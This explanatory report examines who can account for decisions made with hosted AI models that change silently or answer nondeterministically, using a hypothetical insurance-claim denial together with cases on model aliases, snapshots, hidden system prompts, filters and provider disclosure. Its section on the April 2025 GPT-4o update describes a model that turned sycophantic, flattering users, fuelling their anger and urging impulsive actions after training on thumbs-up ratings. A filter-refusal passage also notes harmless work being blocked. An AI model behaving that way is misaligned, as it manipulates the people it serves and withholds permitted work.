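# Accountability when a hosted AI model changes silently or answers nondeterministically

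## What produces a hosted model's answer, and who must account for it

A hosted AI model runs on another company's computers. Users reach it over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Organisations rent large language models, which read and write text, to avoid owning the hardware and maintaining the system. Some now rely on them for decisions about people, such as whom to interview for a job or which insurance claims to pay.

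Anyone who later checks such a decision by resending the original request may prove very little about it, for two reasons. The company that runs the model may have made a *silent update* since then, a change that affects behaviour and that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. Identical requests can also get different answers even when nothing has changed, which engineers call *nondeterminism*.

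The *provider* is the company that develops a model and serves it over the internet. A *host* serves models that others developed, and a *deployer* builds a hosted model into its own product or decisions. The deployer rents a *served system*, which includes everything that shapes an answer: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the serving software, the standing instructions, the safety filters, the routing and the settings.

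### A claim denied in March

In a hypothetical case, an insurer has built a claims agent on a hosted model. In March a customer claims for water damage after a pipe bursts. The agent reads the file, looks up the policy and denies the claim, on the ground that the pipe had been leaking for months, which the policy excludes. In October the customer challenges the denial, first with the insurer and then before an ombudsman. The insurer still has the claim file, the denial letter and the name of the model it called, but to explain the denial it also needs to know how the system got from the file to the letter.

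### From the claim file to the denial letter

The request starts in the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and settings and makes it an agent. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The insurer's harness gathers the claim file and the policy wording, sends them to the model, carries out any action the response calls for, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back, so one denial may rest on a dozen requests. If the insurer wrote the harness, it controls this step and can log all of it. The insurer can also rent the harness. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the September 2026 release of an Agents API in which OpenAI runs the harness, including the "compaction" that shortens a long history. The input the model received when it made the decision then depends partly on the provider's software.

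When results get worse, the harness deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of a coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. Later releases did not fix significantly more bugs, but they used nearly twice as many tokens (units of text) and tool calls. According to the paper, users who complain of worse results after such updates usually blame the model. The experiment covers only one harness and one kind of work, but it gives the insurer enough reason to check its own release history first.

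The next component is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions placed before the user's input. The insurer writes one ("assess household claims under these rules") and can keep a copy, but the provider may add text of its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer without having supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, took this as a sign that OpenAI inserts text that the developer's prompt does not replace. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* posted what appears to be a longer version of this text, with defaults for formatting, verbosity and tone. If the provider inserts the date, an insurer that re-sends its March request word for word in October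 is sending the model a different input. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a core system prompt for its own apps, but according to its *System prompts*, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

A router then decides which model, or which copy of it, handles the request. The deployer can read any routing rules in its own harness, but Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine providers and found none whose API responses disclosed the route a request had taken on the provider's side. A response normally includes the model's name, but this is the provider's own claim, and no public mechanism lets an outsider check it against the weights, system prompt and filters actually in use.

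An input filter, a classifier that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, may stop a request before the model produces anything. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the deployer then gets a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a policy area such as biological harm but sometimes with no category. Harmless work can also trigger the filter. A deployer can choose to have refused requests retried on another model, which in the default mode Anthropic picks by rules it does not publish for each model. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker showing the handoff. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. Those responses carry no handoff marker, but the model name and usage record still show the switch. An insurer that saved only the text of the answers would not have this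 evidence. Hosts may also add their own filters. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not.

The software then splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the model's weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The provider holds the weights, or the host does if it serves someone else's model. The deployer cannot inspect the weights or observe the numerical computation, which runs on the serving company's processors. Small rounding differences in the computation's many multiplications and additions can shift the probabilities from one run to the next.

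### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, gives an example in which the user's message is "Hello!". For the first token of the reply, it lists "Hello" with a log-probability of −0.317 and "Hi" with −1.319, which correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different pick near the start can lead to a different answer.

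The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Counting only the two greetings, the probability of "Hello" rises above 99% at a temperature of 0.2 and falls to about 62% at 2. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable token. A related setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a given share of the probability.

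Suppose that in March the model assigned a probability of 70% to "deny" and 30% to "approve". At temperature 1, the insurer would have paid about three of ten identical claims, so the customer's denial was partly bad luck. But the insurer might not have been able to read those odds from the response it received. Many models write out long reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning may have made the verdict nearly certain by the time they reach it. The chance of a denial is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and a single response contains only one sample of that reasoning.

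Deployers can no longer control sampling on some leading models. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no log-probabilities. OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models through one interface, warns in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings. If an insurer sent "temperature 0" with every request to that model through OpenRouter, its logs would record a setting that had no effect. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, and even where the seed works, it does not guarantee identical results.

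### Filters on the way out, and actions in the world

An output filter can cut an answer off partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* dates this feature of its API to the Claude 4 models. If the deployer has switched on automatic retry, a substitute model then takes over. When the deployer receives text as the model generates it, the substitute continues from the partial answer, so two models may have written one claim denial letter. When the deployer waits for the complete response, the partial answer is discarded and the substitute starts over. In both cases the provider controls the filter, and the deployer sees a marker but not the rule behind it.

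Some outputs are *tool calls*, structured requests to run a function, such as fetching the policy, looking up earlier claims or recording a denial. The model only generates the function's name and inputs. OpenAI warns that the inputs may be malformed or include parameters the function does not have, and tells developers to validate them before acting on them. Control then generally returns to the insurer, whose harness executes the call and can log both the call and its result. The log matters because the contents of the database behind the tool may have changed by October.

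The insurer can therefore document both ends of the path well but very little of the middle. The provider can in principle document the middle, but it knows little about what the insurer's staff did with the output. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications, concludes that no single actor has a complete view of such a system.

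### What it means to account for a decision

Much of the literature on algorithms uses a definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor. This definition is narrower than the loose use of "accountability" to mean good conduct, which is also common. Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but often secure redress.

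In the invented case, the insurer is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum. The model is neither. It has no obligations, and nothing it generates in October counts as the insurer's justification unless the insurer adopts it. Publishing information does not satisfy the definition either. Bovens treats transparency as at most a precondition, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. By the reasoning of *Accountability Capture* (2025), records likewise support accountability to the extent that they help an actor give its account to a forum. Even an excellent, detailed technical report from the provider can therefore leave the ombudsman without an answer about this claim.

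### Four questions inside one complaint

The customer asks, "Why did you deny my claim?" That complaint contains four questions, and they need different evidence.

Establishing what happened means identifying the inputs, the served system that processed them, the output and what the harness did next. The insurer can establish its own part from its logs, but it depends on what the provider reports for the rest.

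*Why did it happen?* The customer may want to know the stated ground for the denial or what caused it. The letter gives the slow leak as the ground. That doesn't establish that evidence of a leak caused the denial, because a model's stated reason is itself generated text and need not describe the computation that led to the verdict. The provider may also withhold the model's reasoning. Anthropic offers developers a summary of it, and a prompt that asks for the reasoning verbatim can trigger a refusal. The cause might lie anywhere in the system, from a harness release to chance in sampling the model's output.

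The insurer can estimate how often the model would deny the claim by *resampling*, which means sending the same recorded input to the model many times. If the model denies the claim 98 times out of 100 in October, that rate describes the system served in October. That rate applies to March only if the system has not changed in any way that matters to the claim. For the same reason, a single approval in October does not show that the March denial was a malfunction.

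*Who answers for it?* This depends on duties and on the norms by which a forum judges, so no experiment can settle it. It can also be answered while the other questions remain open. The ombudsman may uphold the complaint because the insurer cannot justify the denial under its own policy, even if nobody ever learns whether a filter or a random draw caused it. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that writers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability; they call explainability alone "description without judgement". This confusion can let an insurer avoid the question of its duty by saying "we cannot reproduce the decision, so we cannot be held to it".

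### Answering for a system that another company controls

Bovens wrote about public officials, who can usually be expected to know and direct what they are explaining. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) applies his definition to hosted models and identifies an assumption that few writers state, which is that whoever explains a system to the forum also controls it, including when and how it changes. With a hosted model, the deployer is responsible for the system, but the provider controls the model inside it. If the ombudsman asks whether anything changed between March and October, the insurer can report on its own software and pass on whatever the provider chooses to disclose about the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) similarly argues that AI supply chains spread responsibility over many firms, while traditional approaches to accountability often assume more central control.

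The insurer should still answer for the hosted model's output, just as insurers have always answered for the work of outside surveyors. A customer rightly does not care whose employee inspected the pipe. But a surveyor has notes, can come to the hearing, and can say if she has changed her mind since March. With a hosted model, there may be no surviving copy of the March system that anyone outside the provider can query, and the provider is not a party to the complaint.

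The insurer could also have chosen a model whose weights it held and ran on its own machines. Facchini's argument excludes such models because the deployer decides when they change. By renting a model instead, the insurer accepted the provider's control over part of its decisions. How much of the blame it can pass on is a hard question, but renting the model and keeping records were the insurer's own conduct. The ombudsman can fairly ask it to justify both, including why, seven months later, it can produce only the name of the system that denied the claim.

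## What a model name refers to

The model name in the insurer's log may be less specific than it looks. A *family name*, such as GPT-5 or Gemini Flash, refers to a product line. An *alias* is a name that the provider re-points to newer versions. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name, but it is still only one part of the served system.

A name at any of these levels can stay the same while something more specific changes. Google released four models under the Gemini Flash name between May and September 2026, from gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at gemini-3-flash-preview in January and at gemini-3.5-flash in May. The served system can change even when the weights don't. Facchini gives the example of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic redeployed on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the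 same weights.

Facchini uses the term *product drift* when the model a name refers to is replaced or removed, and *version drift* when the name still refers to the same model but the way it is served has changed. If the insurer re-sends its March request in October and gets an approval, it has tested a different model if product drift occurred, or the same model under different conditions if version drift occurred.

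The name of a model family is too broad for a claim about safety or fairness. In *The Moving Target*, Fan (2026) audited twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open-source chat models and concluded that a trust score applies to a dated checkpoint, not to a release line. The audit did not cover closed commercial APIs, whose customers cannot inspect the checkpoint.

### Ten releases behind deepseek-chat

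For two years, customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could call its general-purpose model by the alias deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases behind that name in nineteen months:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
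| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

Suppose the insurer's agent had called deepseek-chat and the disputed denial dated from March 2025. By October the name referred to V3.2-Exp. In March it had referred to V3 until the 24th and V3-0324 after that, so a log that recorded only the month would not be enough to identify the model that denied the claim. DeepSeek reported that the March update raised the model's score on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 39.6 to 59.4. A mathematics test is weak evidence about insurance claims, but the jump is large enough that the two models can't be assumed to read a plumber's report the same way.

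DeepSeek tied each of these updates to a named version and a date, so none of them were silent. A deployer that kept exact timestamps can look up which model it was using, except perhaps on the day of a switch, since DeepSeek's log generally gives no time of day. But the deployer can't use the name deepseek-chat to call the old model again.

In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at its V4-Flash model and scheduled the name for retirement on 24 July. Customers who moved to the more specific name deepseek-v4-flash did not get a fixed snapshot either. On 31 July DeepSeek put a new model behind that name, with the same architecture and size but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to instructions. On 10 September it retired that model too and routed the name to V4.1 Flash.

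A fixed snapshot can also be mistaken for an alias. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's model names have denoted fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, even though they no longer contain a date. Yet elsewhere in the paper they give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias. If specialists can confuse the two, a claims department probably will too. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, so the deployer has to check what the provider promises about it.

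### When Gemini 3.7 Flash became 3.8

Google's guide to the Gemini models divides names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A "latest" name is an alias that Google switches with every new release. A stable name points to a specific model, and Google recommends stable names for most production apps, but it promises only that stable models "usually don't change".

Google made gemini-3.7-flash generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. If the insurer had followed Google's advice and called gemini-3.7-flash by name, a different model would have started deciding its claims without any change to the insurer's code. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but Facchini points out that the model's response does not show it.

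The redirect replaced one model with a noticeably different one. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the new model scores 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 81.6% for the old one. On a banking benchmark, the new model scores 38.1% and the old one 30.9%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they are almost equal, at 45.4% and 45.7% respectively. How much the switch would affect the insurer therefore depends on the task, and public benchmarks can't show its effect on claims handling.

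Google's own example of a stable name did not last either. An earlier 2026 version of the guide used gemini-3.5-flash, but on 8 October Google redirected that name to gemini-3.6-flash, the example in the current version. Customers had no obvious way to specify a more exact version. Google's reference page, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, lists only gemini-3.8-flash, with no dated snapshot.

Google does not always redirect old model names. When it shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June 2026, it recommended replacements and left customers to switch. This is less convenient than a redirect but better for accountability, because a deployer notices when its requests stop working, and in the meantime no decision carries the name of a model that did not make it.

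### One dated name, two refusal rates

Even a dated version name may refer to more than one served system. In June 2026 a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through both OpenRouter and Google's own API. The results appeared on the forum LessWrong as *the name is not the model*. Eleven AI graders judged the responses, and by their median verdict the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. OpenRouter's responses carried a dated version name ending in 20260219, while Google's carried only the undated name, so this first comparison could have involved two different snapshots.

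The tester then compared two routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version. One complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. Their results differed on 25 requests, and the same route complied each time. The tester repeated 20 of the requests five times on each route and the gap remained, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In a further result, the measured compliance rate under the dated name fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. This is harder to interpret because the tester drew only one response per request in each run, and 36 of the 100 individual outcomes flipped between the first two runs even though the overall rate stayed at 57%. OpenRouter may also have changed how it divided requests between routes. The test covers one model and one intermediary, and only OpenRouter's own labels identify the routes. It shows that a dated name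 can cover very different behaviour, but not how often that happens or whether the weights, a hidden prompt or something else caused the difference.

### What providers disclose

To rely on a provider's published safety tests, an auditor needs a *chain of custody*, a checkable link between the model that was tested and the model that gave an answer. Abraham and Bucknall used their Silent Updates Scorecard to look for this link at nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

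The Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts only. Most yes-or-no questions are scored 0 or 1, and questions with numerical answers are scored up to 3. A provider can score at most 37 points. One person scored all the providers using public documentation and ordinary API access, and supported each score with a quoted passage, its source and the date of access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the providers.

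Totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4. They are hard to interpret, partly because Meta kept its API behind a preview or waiting list for some of the study, which limited what the rater could check. The individual counts are more useful:

| What the provider makes public | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
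| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A central map from aliases to their current snapshots | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A checkable link from an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

The middle counts depend on judgements about how clear documentation has to be, so a second rater might well have changed one of them. The zeros are more reliable because Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documentation for a counterexample to each, and a single one would have overturned the result. All of the counts concern what outsiders can verify, so a provider may keep excellent internal records of which model served which request and still get a zero.

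Seven of the nine providers also run a consumer chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. If the ombudsman entered the disputed claim into the provider's chatbot, the result would be weak evidence about the insurer's agent, which calls the API.

### From GPT-5's safety tests to its API

Even when a model has unusually full documentation, it can be unclear which version its published evaluation scores describe. For GPT-5, OpenAI published a forty-page report on safety evaluations, called a system card, with scores for several categories of harmful content. The scores are for systems OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not specify in the card which snapshot it evaluated.

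If the insurer had pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07 and logged that name with every claim, it could show the ombudsman which model it had requested, but not that the published scores describe that model. Even if OpenAI published a table matching names to snapshots, an outsider would still have to take its word that the named snapshot had answered. It would also remain unclear which content rules applied in March, because OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service rather than specific snapshots.

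Anthropic comes closest to closing the first gap. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but those scores do not measure the model that customers get.

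*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reaches a similar verdict. It reviews the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts and finds that none meets its full standard for a chain of custody. That standard includes a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims. Both audits rest on companies' public documentation, so their agreement mainly confirms that the information is missing there. It does not add a second measurement of how often models change.

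The ICML paper also reports four small probes of live systems. They covered models that steer a conversation away from danger without refusing, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness. Observable behaviour could vary in each of these respects. The paper concludes that nobody outside can attribute the variation to a particular cause without a public link between the served system and a particular evaluated model.

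### The same model from different hosts

When several companies host the same model, its name can refer to several different systems. For example, a host may store the weights at lower numerical *precision*, using fewer bits per number, which saves memory but can change the answers. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, only Together AI publishes the precision it uses, which makes it hard for the other six to argue that doing so is impractical.

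Filters also differ between hosts. Azure, for example, adds default filtering to OpenAI's models, so an insurer that moved from OpenAI's API to Azure could see different refusals with the same model and prompts.

Hosts can retire the same model months apart. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The gap for Cohere's command-r-03-2024 was about eleven months. DeepSeek replaced V3.1 behind the name deepseek-chat in September 2025, Together AI removed V3.1 from its shared service on 14 May 2026, and Baseten followed on 24 June. According to Baseten's *Model Deprecation (DeepSeek v3.1, MiniMax m2.5)*, requests to the old name now return an error, though customers can ask for a dedicated deployment with the old weights.

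A model that its developer has withdrawn may still be available from another host, in which case someone investigating an old decision can send it the recorded input. But that host's numerical precision, filters and software may differ from the original host's, so the result is evidence about the model's weights more than about the system that produced the original answer.

Replicate goes further than the other hosts in fixing what a name refers to. It identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a string calculated from the deployment's contents, so in practice any change produces a different string. Old versions remain available under their hashes. The customer still relies on Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, so Abraham and Bucknall slightly overstate the case when they write that an evaluator who has recorded the hash can later verify that the deployment is bit-for-bit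 identical to the one tested. Even so, a host cannot re-point a content hash to a new model the way Google re-pointed gemini-3.7-flash.

A provider of closed models could adopt the same scheme, since publishing a hash does not reveal the weights. The provider would have to decide what the hash covers. If the two Gemini routes in the June test differed only in a hidden prompt, a hash of the weights would have been the same for both.

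### What a pinned snapshot promises

Deployers can avoid aliases by *pinning*, which means calling a snapshot by its exact name. Facchini read the documentation of five providers and one host in October 2026 and found that four of the six offer pinned names. Anthropic promises most firmly that the model behind a pinned name will not change, but its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can change the same model's output.

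At best, then, pinning protects against product drift but not version drift, and only until the provider retires the snapshot. None of the contracts that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. Pinning would still help the insurer considerably. If the insurer had pinned a snapshot in March and the provider still served it in October, the insurer could test the claim on what the provider says are the same weights. There would then be far fewer possible reasons for a different answer.

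Many developers do not even pin a version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports a scan of 200 open-source Python systems that use language models, in which 72 systems (36%) called models without pinning a version. The scan raised 2,472 alerts across those 72 systems, and the paper attributes this to developers repeating an alias throughout a project once they adopt it. Of 23 flagged cases checked by hand, 22 were correct. Open-source projects may, however, be less careful than an insurer with a compliance department.

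## Changes to models and serving behind an unchanged name

A deployer can keep the same model name, prompt and settings and still start getting different answers. *Behaviour drift* is a change over time in how a served system responds to the same inputs. It can come from product drift or version drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can break behaviour an application relies on. The wider sense works better for a disputed insurance claim, because an intended change can also reverse a verdict.

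### Behaviour, capability and chance

An update can change a model's *behaviour* (what it does with the prompt it actually gets) without changing its *capability* (what it can do when given a suitable prompt). Suppose the insurer's harness expects the single word "deny" or "approve", and after an update the model starts adding a sentence of explanation. The harness can't parse the verdict, so claims processing stops, even though the model's verdicts are as accurate as before.

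Random variation can also look like drift. If a model denies a claim 70% of the time, two tries on the unchanged system will give opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Anyone comparing answers from March and October therefore needs to know how often the same system gives different answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the necessary check a null test, which takes two independent samples from the same model and treats any difference between them as noise.

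It is easy to blame the provider too soon. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function. The code passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a hint of silent infrastructure changes. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed on one run and failed on another, so chance could explain the failure equally well. They acknowledge that a deployer who sees a change can't easily tell whether it came from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or ordinary randomness.

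### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Papers published in 2026 still cite a comparison of two models that are now long obsolete. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used OpenAI's API with its default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness. GPT-4's results changed a great deal on most of the tasks:

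| Task and measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime or composite? (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| How many "happy" numbers are in this interval? (correct) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (answered) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems (code passed as delivered) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches (exact answer) | 1.2% | 37.8% |
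| US medical licensing questions (correct) | 86.6% | 82.4% |

A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. On an eighth task, visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5's performance often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

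Much of the change came from how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt for the number questions included an instruction to think step by step. In March GPT-4 wrote out the steps, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June it usually gave only the answer, so the instruction made almost no difference to accuracy, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to four.

Formatting caused similar trouble on the 50 programming problems, where the June model put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June model passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March model. The very low March score on Wikipedia questions had a related cause, as GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the agent software couldn't read.

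The medical questions matter most for an individual complaint. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June model corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. An insurer could similarly see a nearly stable denial rate while many customers got a different decision. Some of the changed medical answers may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Answers differed between the two versions on 27% of questions, far more than randomness would explain.

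OpenAI had dated both snapshots, so this was not a silent update. Chishti and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the fall in working code happened "without any version change". The comparison shows what a deployer would have experienced if the model name it used had been switched from the March snapshot to the June one. On the day of the switch, a deployer could have run its own prompts on both snapshots, as the researchers did, but only because OpenAI still served the March one.

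*ChatLog* (Tu et al., 2023) also tracked ChatGPT over the same year, at shorter intervals. ChatGPT's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Its score on recognising emotions rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, but had fallen back to 25.10% by September. The clearest changes came between March and April and between June and July, with stable results in between. That pattern fits updates better than random variation, though the researchers could only infer when OpenAI had made them.

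### Changed behaviour or lost ability

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argued that the GPT-4 results showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability, contrary to some headlines that year, which said ChatGPT was getting dumber. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive and takes months for the largest models. Developers then shape its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and which they repeat regularly. Behaviour should therefore vary much more than capability during a model's life.

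Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest criticism was that the first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

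Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and on this version the score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about what a model would get on a balanced test by always answering "composite". The March score is well above chance, which seems to contradict the critics, but Narayanan and Kapoor used harder composites, excluding every number with a prime factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. Once the March model wrote out its steps, it could identify even numbers as composite from the last digit. It probably tested the easy numbers properly and answered the hard ones without properly checking them.

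Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of this establishes a loss of ability. A different prompt might have got the June model to reason, and its code improved once someone removed the formatting. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. But Chen and colleagues are right that a deployer's fixed prompt can stop giving the results it used to. Their critics accept this and warn that such drift can break products built on the API.

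The model's behaviour matters most to the insurer's customer, because the denial came from the prompt the insurer actually used. Its capability matters more when judging what the insurer did afterwards. If a small change to the prompt would have restored the old results, the ombudsman can ask why the insurer didn't notice the problem and make that change.

The insurer would have had little help from the provider. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

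### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o markedly more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation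 published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update based on the users' response and later said this was "the wrong call".

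The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause it. If users favoured flattery in the ratings used for training, they would probably favour it in the test too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the earlier model, the updated model, the updated model with a revised system prompt, and then the earlier model again.

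Users could have known about the update that Friday, but not much about what it did. In its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and promised a more proactive model that guides conversations better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that day that OpenAI had published no new benchmark results. The update had a public date but no version name of its own, so it counts as a silent update despite these announcements. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the change proactively and had given too little information in its notes.

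Such notes may be vague for a reason besides carelessness. In an August 2024 entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to describe exactly how a model's responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem.

According to Neowin, the April update was not yet available through the API, so it would not have affected the insurer's claims agent, but it would have affected a claims handler who pasted the file into ChatGPT that weekend. She could have saved the conversation and noted the time, but she had no version name to use to call the same model again.

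On 6 June 2025, OpenAI began rolling back a snapshot of its o4-mini model, deployed less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI caught this problem faster than the sycophancy in April, which its tools were not yet measuring.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs of 2025

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August 2025, faults in the serving system degraded several Claude models at once.

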